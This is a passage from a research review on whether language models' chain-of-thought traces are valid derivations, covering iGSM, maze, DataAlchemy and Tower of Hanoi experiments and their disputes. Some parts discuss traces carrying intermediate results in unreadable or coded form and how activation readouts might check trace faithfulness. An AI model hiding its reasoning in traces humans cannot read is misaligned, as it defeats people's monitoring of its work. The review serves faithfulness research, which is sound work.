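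The maze finding therefore also holds for traces written in sentences, but the details make it less striking. In 377 of the 384 traces, a step used the wrong input. In 234 of those cases, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value, and in 119 the model later multiplied the error by zero. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 numbers and any product that includes a zero is zero. With ordinary numbers, most of these errors would presumably have led to wrong answers, and the share of correct answers with invalid traces would have been smaller.

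Some steps that look lucky may reflect calculations the model did internally but didn't write down. In one example, the model writes f × q where q is 13, but then continues as if q were 0, the value it needed. The trace never derives this 0. The model may have worked it out internally and attached the wrong letter, or it may have written 0 because zeros are so common. To find out, an experimenter could collect steps in which the missing value isn't zero and see whether the model still writes the right number with the wrong letter.

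Calculations from the published counts also show that, at 23 operations, 94% of answers were correct after a trace the checker judged valid, compared with 32% after an invalid one. As in the mazes, validity is a good predictor of a correct answer even where it is far from a guarantee.

The 31.6% share of correct answers with invalid traces also depends on the training run. Ye and colleagues originally reported that 76.8% of solutions at 23 operations had both a correct answer and a valid trace, almost twice the new model's 39.7%. That leaves at most 23.2% with a correct answer and an invalid trace, so the share of their model's correct answers with invalid traces must have been below 31.6%, assuming that the two checkers are equally strict. Puduppully and colleagues couldn't reproduce the higher accuracy. The accuracy of their own clean runs differed by ten points at 23 operations, although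 68% of correct answers had valid traces in both runs, and 71% did after twice as much training.

### Swapped and scrambled traces

The swapped-trace experiment gives a different result here than in the mazes. A model trained on traces from other problems answered 81.7% of problems correctly within the training range, although none of its traces was valid. But most problems in that range are short. The model solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, 66% of those with eight, and only 20% of those with 15. Beyond the training range it scored about 17%, hardly more than it would have scored by always answering zero.

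The swapped traces did not help even on short problems. A model that had learned to write no trace got 87.6% right over the same range and did at least as well as the swapped model at every number of operations. Puduppully and colleagues describe a swapped trace as "pure ritual", which seems right. In two of their examples, about the bones of a shark and the animals in a "Newt Nook", the model writes almost the same three lines about canned peas and canned broth, then gives the correct answer. The swapped model's 81.7% therefore reflects how much it can do without a useful trace, and is not evidence that an irrelevant trace helps.

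In a further experiment, the researchers scrambled the beginning of each training trace. They took the first 10% of the sentences, rounded up to whole sentences, and put their tokens in random order. (Because of the rounding, this scrambles 21% of the tokens.) The model learned to begin with a jumble of this kind and continue in proper sentences:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
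|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The checker rejects any trace that begins with a jumble, so the model with 10% scrambling matches the clean model's accuracy without writing any valid traces. The content of the trace may still matter. Most of each trace was intact, and the opening sentences often just copy a number from the problem, as "w = 18" does. Accuracy also fell quickly as the scrambling increased.

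The 30% model can still use what it has scrambled. In one trace, the first readable sentence uses the letter B with the value 13, and a later one uses K with the value 22. The scrambled text contains both letters and both numbers, but no sentence a person could follow. The 13 is the correct total number of supermarkets on "Wall Street", which takes several steps to work out. (The paper's annotation matches the 13 to a different quantity, whose value is actually 6.) This is a real example of what Levy and colleagues described with their coded Catalan numbers, a trace that seems to carry intermediate results in a form people can't read.

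### Does a short solution show a plan?

Ye and colleagues noticed that their models almost never calculated a quantity the question didn't need. They concluded that a model must determine which quantities are needed before it writes the first step. For further evidence, they used *probes*, small classifiers trained to detect a fact from a model's activations. They applied a probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. On problems with 15 operations, it was about 99% accurate at predicting whether a given quantity was needed.

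Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces never contained an unnecessary step either. When they trained a model on traces that calculate every quantity in the problem, it did the same. At 15 operations, only 40% of its traces were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on traces without them, and 38% of the problems had no unnecessary quantities to leave out. The tendency to write short solutions therefore comes from the training data. This doesn't rule out planning, because a model could learn from such data to work out which steps are needed.

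Models trained on these longer traces also did better on the hardest problems. On problems that took 23 operations, two training runs scored 69% and 67%, while two clean runs scored 58% and 47%. This may be because traces covering every quantity are longer, so a 23-operation solution was less unusual for these models.

A second test checks whether the model uses the question to plan its solution. In every training problem, the question asks for the quantity at the end of the chain, the one that no other quantity depends on. A model could write the shortest possible solutions by always working toward that quantity, without using the question to decide what it needs. The researchers therefore kept the problem text and asked about a different quantity. In the manatee example, they might ask only for the salivary glands per manatee, which makes both organ totals unnecessary.

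Among correctly answered problems with 20 operations, the share with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with many more irrelevant sentences. Between 89% and 97% of the unnecessary quantities were on the chain to the old end point, although quantities on that chain made up only 18 to 28% of those available. The model evidently has some tendency to solve for the old end point.

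Puduppully and colleagues conclude that short solutions in iGSM result from how the questions are posed. But even in the harder version, about 90% of the correct solutions to changed questions contained nothing unnecessary. A model that only worked toward the old end point would presumably have done much worse, so the clean model must usually take the question into account.

Ye and colleagues had also tried changed questions, and regarded the extra steps as planning errors. When their model wrote an unnecessary quantity, the probe had usually already classified it as needed. This links the activations to the trace, which the text alone could not do. It remains unclear whether the model uses the information the probe finds. One test would be to change the activations so that the probe classifies a quantity as unnecessary, then check whether the model leaves it out.

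### Why swapped traces fail here but not in the mazes

In the mazes, swapped traces often worked better than correct ones on unfamiliar layouts. In iGSM, they were useless once the problems got long. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of unfamiliarity differ. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, while a longer word problem requires a longer chain of calculations and so depends more on intermediate results in the text.

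The form of the answer could explain just as much. The answer to a maze is a list of cells, and the model can use the cells it has already written to choose the next one. It can therefore solve the maze step by step while writing the answer, even if the trace is worthless. The answer in iGSM is a single number, so a model with an irrelevant trace has nowhere to write down intermediate results before answering.

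Correct traces were also harder to write for the mazes, and the models often made mistakes in them. iGSM traces are short, and the clean model makes hardly any mistakes within its training range, so swapping the traces makes the task only slightly easier.

Experimenters could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. To test whether the form of the answer matters, they could train a swapped-trace model on iGSM to answer with a list of all the needed values in order, ending with the one the question asks for. If that model does about as well as the clean one at 23 operations, the single-number answer was the problem. They could run the reverse test in the mazes by asking only for the length of the route. If the form of the answer is what matters, swapped traces should stop working on long routes.

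To test depth, they could give the existing swapped model iGSM problems with an unfamiliar structure but only a few operations, and give the maze models larger grids with longer routes. If depth is what matters, the swapped models should solve the problems with the new structure and fail on the larger grids. Sorting the existing maze results by route length would be a first step that takes less work.

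### Looking up a fact

Bhambri and colleagues, whose user ratings of traces were discussed earlier and who are in the same research group as the maze team, also trained models on correct and incorrect traces for answering questions about a text. Each trace has two parts, the type of question and the fact that answers it, so a program can check both. To make an incorrect trace, the researchers chose a wrong type and a wrong fact but kept the correct answer. They tested two small pre-trained models on three collections of questions: CoTemp, which covers overlapping periods; MARCO, which has real search queries and long passages; and bAbI, which requires simple deductions from short stories.

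| Questions | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

No kind of training does best in every row. In five of the six rows, training without traces does about as well as the best alternative, which suggests that these questions don't need much intermediate work. The same was true of the short iGSM problems.

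The best-known result from this study is that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. The researchers don't explain in the abstract or introduction how they calculated this figure. If it is a share of all test problems, it is less surprising than it sounds, because the models often failed to write a correct trace. On CoTemp, for instance, Qwen identified the right type of question only 47% of the time after training on correct traces, so at most 47% of its traces were fully correct. Other figures are hard to reconcile. For Llama on MARCO, the researchers report correct traces before wrong answers in up to 94.8% of samples, but their table shows the same model answering 33.7% of the questions correctly.

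The incorrect traces may not have been as wrong as intended. On MARCO, models trained on wrong facts picked out the right fact more often than models trained on correct ones (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen, 43.9% against 21.4% for Llama), which makes the good answers from the models trained on wrong facts much less surprising. The researchers also tested whether trace and answer were statistically independent in the models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant link and called independence "correct", but failing to find a link doesn't prove that there is none. The study does show that training on a wrong label and a wrong fact needn't ruin the answers, but it provides little evidence about problems in which each step depends on the one before.

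### Noisy traces in a larger model

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, worked with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a pre-trained model about 250 times the size of the iGSM models. They first showed that it improves in maths and coding after training on 17,000 long traces from a reasoning model. They then damaged a set of 4,618 maths traces in various ways and compared average scores on four maths tests:

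| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| All reflective keywords removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, written solution kept | 49.5% |
| Steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps hardly does. The row for random digits does not show that the numbers are unimportant, because a model can learn the correct digits even when many of the digits it learns from are random. If 70% of them are random, the correct digit still appears in its place about 37% of the time (the untouched 30%, plus a tenth of the rest by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns these proportions and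 writes the most probable digit will write the correct one. When all digits are random, the model can learn only to write random digits, and the score collapses.

Shuffling the steps of a trace can also break its logic as well as change its structure. If a step uses a result that is derived only later, the iGSM checker would reject the trace for using something undefined. The drop from 66.3% to 56.1% is therefore evidence that the logical order of a trace matters to a pre-trained model. Removing keywords such as "wait" lowered the score by only about three points, which fits the view that they are mostly style.

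Wrong steps can be useful in training if the trace corrects them. Part 2.2 of *Physics of Language Models* trained models on iGSM traces in which a correction immediately follows each mistake, and accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. Uncorrected errors are very different training material, even though corrected errors also put false statements into the trace.

### Does rewarding answers repair the steps?

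Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't score the reasoning steps, but they could still improve if better steps lead to better answers. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025), by Soumya Rani Samineni and others in Kambhampati's group, looked for this effect on GSM8K, the collection of about 8,500 school maths problems in ordinary English that iGSM imitates. Since no program can check such traces, the researchers had language models look for errors in individual steps. They call a trace *coherent* if its steps have none of these errors, which is necessary but not sufficient for validity. Traces were more coherent after training, especially on problems the model had newly learned to solve.

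The researchers insist that this isn't validity, since a trace can misread the question in its first line and then proceed without a local error. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) draws this distinction differently, and there a step that follows a gap can be valid but incoherent. The result also relies on language models as judges, with the weaknesses described earlier. The survey cites more direct evidence that validity is a problem in free English too. In ProcessBench, where human experts marked the errors, invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad problems. As in iGSM, right answers with wrong steps seem easiest to find on hard problems.

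In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) asked how much bad training data reinforcement learning can make up for. They collected six kinds of mistake that a small model, OLMo-2-1B, makes on GSM8K, such as using the wrong operator or forgetting a step. A program inserted these mistakes into correct solutions and carried each one through the remaining steps. They varied the kind, position and amount of error, which gave 361 training sets, including one without errors.

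Before reinforcement learning, the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of two attempts fell from 43.6% with clean examples to an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupted. Scores fell most when the examples had a correct trace and a wrong final answer, and least when they had a wrong trace and a correct answer. After reinforcement learning, all the models scored about 60%, and the worst was 1.8 points below the one that had started from clean examples.

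Eight tiny examples worked even better. Each was laid out like a worked solution but contained a false sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After training on these examples and then the same reinforcement learning, the model solved 69.3% of the problems, compared with 35.0% for a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Eight examples with correct sums led to 60.9%. False sums seem unlikely to be better training material than correct ones, so chance probably accounts for much of the gap between 69.3% and 60.9%.

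Misra and colleagues think the model learns the form from the examples and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. Part of the examples' benefit may simply be better formatting, since an answer counts only if it is in an exact format, and the model without examples wrote badly formatted traces. With 32 attempts per problem, that model reached 80.1%, within ten points of the others, so it could often solve the problems but did so less reliably.

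The title claims more than the experiment measured. After reinforcement learning, the researchers scored the final answers but not the reasoning steps, so the models may have stopped making the six kinds of mistake or may have learned to reach the right answer despite them. In the mazes, the same kind of training sometimes raised accuracy while the share of valid traces fell. The researchers could check whether the models had unlearned any of the mistakes by applying their existing rubric for sorting errors by hand to the traces of correct answers from before and after the training.

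## How far results from small controlled tasks apply to frontier models

Valmeekam and colleagues present their maze models as "model organisms", like the flies and mice that biologists study because they can control them closely. Results in mice sometimes hold for people and sometimes don't, so it matters a great deal exactly what researchers claim to have learned from them.

### Existence, frequency and cause

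Researchers draw three kinds of conclusion from small models, often without separating them. The existence claim is that a trace can help a model without being valid. The frequency claim is that this happens often in frontier models. The causal claim is that traces help for some reason other than their meaning.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can benefit from traces that aren't correct derivations. The iGSM model that learned from traces with a scrambled beginning did far better than a model without traces, yet never wrote a valid one. This is not direct evidence about any frontier model, but it rules out the common argument that a frontier model's trace must be a correct derivation because the model does better with it.

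Estimating how often frontier models give correct answers with invalid traces requires a sample of their traces. In iGSM, 31.6% of correct answers to the hardest problems came with an invalid trace, but that rate is for one small model, and there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere. The sample would have to be raw traces drawn at random from a named model on a named kind of problem, each judged by a standard that doesn't depend on the reader. If 20 of 200 traces with correct answers were invalid, the rate would be 10%, give or take about four points, for that model and those problems. Outsiders usually have neither the raw traces nor such a standard.

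Valmeekam and colleagues make the causal claim when they write that their results suggest the effectiveness of traces does not come from their seemingly interpretable content. But models trained on swapped traces and models trained on correct traces may solve mazes in different ways, so the success of the first group doesn't show whether the second group depends on the content of its traces.

Supporting the causal claim would take edits to a single model's traces, such as changing a 21 to 22, that leave the later steps and the answer unchanged. For long problems in iGSM, where swapped traces were useless, the claim already looks doubtful. Puduppully and colleagues call their own conclusions "deliberately narrower" than the claim that chain of thought does not matter. (Results on monitoring don't depend on this kind of transfer, because researchers obtained them on large models to begin with.)

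### What could break the transfer

Frontier models are larger than the models in these experiments. Larger models make fewer mistakes, so more of their traces should be valid. But they can also do more in a single forward pass, so they need the trace less on easy problems, and more of the text could be padding.

Pretraining on human text probably makes reasoning traces more meaningful where they contain numbers and facts, since giving these a private meaning would take extra work. The maze test with Qwen3-8B fits this, because adding swapped traces to the plans gave no improvement over plans alone. But pretraining could also add filler, such as "hmm, wait", that a model trained only on mazes never produces.

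The effect of outcome-based reinforcement learning is harder to predict. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts this training gives models an incentive to write faithful traces. In the maze experiments, it raised the share of valid traces for some models and lowered it for others. Those models trained on a single task, whereas frontier models train on many. The variety might favour ordinary language, because a shorthand that works for mazes is no use in chemistry, but longer training gives a model more opportunity to drift away from ordinary usage. Repeating the maze experiment with a mixture of unrelated tasks would test the effect of variety with fairly little compute.

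Long tasks should make a model more likely to write traces that carry real information, because it needs the intermediate results in the text, as the failure of swapped traces in iGSM suggests. Kambhampati told Quanta that describing one's steps is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution" for a language model, which is more plausible for short problems than for long ones.

Finally, the validators in these experiments reject a trace for a single error. Suppose each step has a 99.9% chance of being right. A trace of 20 steps is free of errors 98% of the time, but a trace of 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. A validator that stops at the first error would also reject "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, let me check that. 17 × 6 = 102", even though the model corrected the mistake. Many of a frontier model's long traces would therefore count as invalid, and the rate of invalid traces would be a poor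 measure of how useful they are.

Given these differences, frontier models probably also give correct answers after traces that contain some errors. They seem much less likely to benefit from completely irrelevant traces, at least on long tasks.

### The "Mirage" dispute

The broadest conclusions from small models come from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* They built an artificial environment called DataAlchemy, in which each problem consists of a string of letters and a list of operations. One operation, f1, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, f2, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The trace contains the string after each intermediate operation, which a program can check in full. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters on these problems alone.

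The models got every trace and answer right on combinations of operations that appeared in the training data. In one test, the researchers used two operations, f1 and f2. They trained a model on f1 then f1, f1 then f2, and f2 then f1, and tested it on f2 then f2. It got the first step right every time but the final answer right only 0.01% of the time. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to get back to four. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

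In the training data for the f2-then-f2 test, every example that began with f2 had f1 as its second operation. A model that always followed f2 with f1, regardless of the second instruction, would have made no mistakes in training. It would also score about the reported 0.01% on the test, because f1 and f2 give the same result for only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (0.006%), those with patterns like ANAN. The experiment therefore shows that a model may learn a shortcut when the data allow one, which is less than the conclusion claims. When about one in 6,700 training examples contained the missing combination, the model quickly learned to handle it.

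In another test, a model trained only on f1 then f2 was asked for f2 then f1. It gave the correct answer every time, but always with a wrong trace. These two operations give the same result in either order, so a model that sticks to its training order still gets the right answer. For APPLE, the correct trace goes through PPLEA to CCYRN, while such a model goes through NCCYR to CCYRN. The wrong traces may well record exactly what the model did, although Zhao and colleagues regard them as a sign of unfaithfulness.

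Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem:

R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here R_test is the expected loss on the test problems, R_train is the average loss on n training examples, B is the largest possible loss, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 if they are the same to 1 if they share no problems. The bound is only an upper limit, so a large Δ permits a large loss but doesn't imply one. When the test contains only new combinations, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss, so the theorem gives no information. Δ was also 1 when the iGSM model, trained on problems with up to 15 operations, was tested on problems with 20, and it got 83.3% of them right.

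In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that reasoning means choosing between approaches and changing direction, which the letter task never requires, and that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason this way. He adds that people also reason badly outside their field, and that the researchers don't compare their models with people or define "real" reasoning.

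The complaint about changing direction is fair for DataAlchemy but not for every small task, since searching a maze regularly involves abandoning one branch for another. The current version of the paper includes much larger models, which partly answers the complaint about size, but a model with 3 billion parameters trained only on letter strings is still very different from one of the same size trained on text. The missing comparison with people matters if the claim is that models don't "genuinely" reason, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that these models failed on new combinations.

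Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach nearly the opposite result with a similar kind of task. Their models learned from short or restricted chains of operations on sequences and then solved longer, unseen combinations, while models trained without intermediate steps did not. They attribute this to the model applying one step at a time, with each step familiar even if the whole chain is new. They prove that the expected loss on the whole task is at most the sum of the losses on the single steps, times a factor that doesn't grow with the number of steps. Roughly, if each of 20 steps goes wrong in 0.1% of cases, the chain goes wrong in at most 2%.

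The proof requires that training covers every kind of step and that the text at each point contains whatever the next step needs. Liang and colleagues found experimentally that explicitly tracking the current state was crucial. This may reconcile the two results. Even a single step is unfamiliar to a model that has never seen the instruction "f2 f2", unless its trace separates the current operation from the rest. If small models succeed or fail depending on such details of the training data, "mirage" is too general a conclusion even for small models.

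### Puzzles with a faulty answer key

Researchers can avoid relying on small models by giving large ones a synthetic task. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple gave four puzzles to models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, whose traces they could read. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The other two puzzles involve swapping checkers and restacking blocks.

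A simulator checked every move in the answers and the candidate solutions in the models' traces. On easy puzzles, the correct solution often appeared early in the trace, and the model then explored wrong ones. On somewhat harder puzzles it appeared late, and beyond a certain size it never appeared. Accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the models wrote shorter traces as the puzzles became harder still. Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

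Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus largely wrote, that the puzzles measured the wrong thing. One of his objections was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens with 12 disks and 82,000 with 13. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks from their revised version. But accuracy had already collapsed at around 8 disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. That doesn't explain the failures well either, because with 8 disks the models typically made their first illegal or wrong move around move 40 of 255, rather than just stopping.

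Lawsen also notes that a model that gets each token right with probability p gets all T tokens right with probability pᵀ, which falls quickly as T grows. All-or-nothing scoring could therefore make a small, steady error rate look like a collapse. As a rough check, one error every 40 moves would leave only about 46% of the 31-move solutions for 5 disks correct, but in the published figures Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those. The error rate per move must have been higher with more disks, so the scoring exaggerates the collapse but doesn't explain all of it.

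The objection about River Crossing was more damaging. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and the simulator had counted every attempt as a failure. A model that correctly answered "impossible" would have scored zero, although Lawsen cites no output that gave this answer. With six pairs, there are only 8,192 ways to distribute twelve people and a boat between two banks, so a simple search program would have revealed the problem almost immediately. Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They maintain their conclusion because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

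Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the solvable versions. It reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzle is easy because repeating one pattern solves it. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Every actor always travels with their own agent, so these moves can't break the rule. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

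The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, to keep each answer short, and Gemini still began to fail at about 8 disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave a model a tool for making each move and showed it the new position before the next one, but this didn't delay the collapse. Lawsen had reported very high accuracy for 15 disks when he asked for a short program instead of a list of moves, but he ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Such programs are also common on the web, and a model that can state the algorithm by writing one may still be unable to carry it out for the 255 moves that 8 disks require.

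These models are now several generations old. In *BeyondBench* (2025), most downloadable models solved the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks and failed with six or more. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk in the training of obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. The point of collapse depends on the model, so a threshold of 8 disks doesn't apply to reasoning models in general.

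The dispute also shows that a program can consistently apply the wrong standard. In River Crossing, nobody had checked that a correct answer existed. Lawsen points out that in the block puzzle, the simulator accepts any legal solution, although the prompt requires the shortest one, which can be much harder to find. The simulator also checks only the lists of moves in a trace, so the sentences between them remain as open to interpretation as in any other trace.

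### Teaching a known procedure to a larger model

One way to narrow the gap between small controlled tasks and frontier models is to take a model already trained on English text and teach it a procedure that a program can check. Zhao and colleagues did this with LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which gave random answers to DataAlchemy problems before this training. After it, both models failed on new combinations, lengths and formats in much the same way as the small models.

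The procedure's rules provide the ground truth here for whether each step is right. But the model's earlier training is mostly unknown, so a researcher can't be sure that the model is using the new procedure and not an older one that produces the same lines. The narrow training may also create the failure it is supposed to reveal. Qwen3-14B can presumably shift letters and then rotate a string if someone asks in plain English. If it fails after learning a special notation from a few combinations, the notation may be the cause. Asking for the same unseen combination in both plain English and the notation would show whether it is.

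Outsiders usually can't train a frontier model, but they can put the procedure in its prompt. *LEAD* (2026) does this for the Tower of Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, and requires the model to write each move and the resulting position. Both are needed because choosing a bad move and losing track of the state can lead to the same wrong position. For example, with three disks on the left peg, the best first move takes the smallest disk to the right peg. If the model writes a position with that disk on the middle peg, it either chose to move the disk there or wrote the right move and then lost track of the state.

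A standard of this kind could also be too strict, because a model that solves the puzzle by another legal route departs from the prescribed procedure without making a mistake. It covers only the formatted moves, not any hidden raw trace the model wrote before them.

### Reading the activations instead of the text

The other approach is to compare the trace with a readout of the model's activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and others, July 2026) proposes that the representations a model can put into words form a global workspace, a term from cognitive science for a store whose contents are available to many separate processes at once. If this is right, the comparison is more promising, because researchers could check whether what the model writes matches what is in the workspace at that moment.

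A good candidate for this kind of check is the iGSM trace in which a model writes f × q, where q is 13, but continues as if q were 0. A readout just before the model writes the result could show whether it represents the correct value (0), the value of q (13), or neither. If it represents 0 as the value of the right quantity, the model probably did the calculation but wrote the wrong letter for that quantity.

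The ground truth would then be what the readout finds, which there are reasons to doubt. As with the probes in iGSM, the model may not use the information the readout finds, and the experimenter would have to change the activations to check. Agreement between the readout and the text is also informative mainly when the readout finds a number before the model writes it. Once the model has written "21", the number is part of its input, so finding 21 in the activations shows little more than that the model has read its own text. A readout limited to things the model can put into words would also miss any part of the computation that can't be put into words, and that part could determine the answer.

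Small models could help to test the readout method itself. An experimenter could train a model on traces in which every number is 10 too high, like the coded Catalan numbers, and see whether the readout gives the real value or the written one. However, the model might calculate with the higher numbers throughout, in which case a readout of 31 for a quantity of 21 would be accurate. To check this, the experimenter would again have to intervene, by replacing the pattern for 31 with the one for 32 and seeing whether the later numbers change as the coded calculation predicts.

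A readout that passed such tests in a small model would still need testing in a large one, where the same concept may take a different form. With most frontier models, outsiders would also have to trust the developer's report of the readout.
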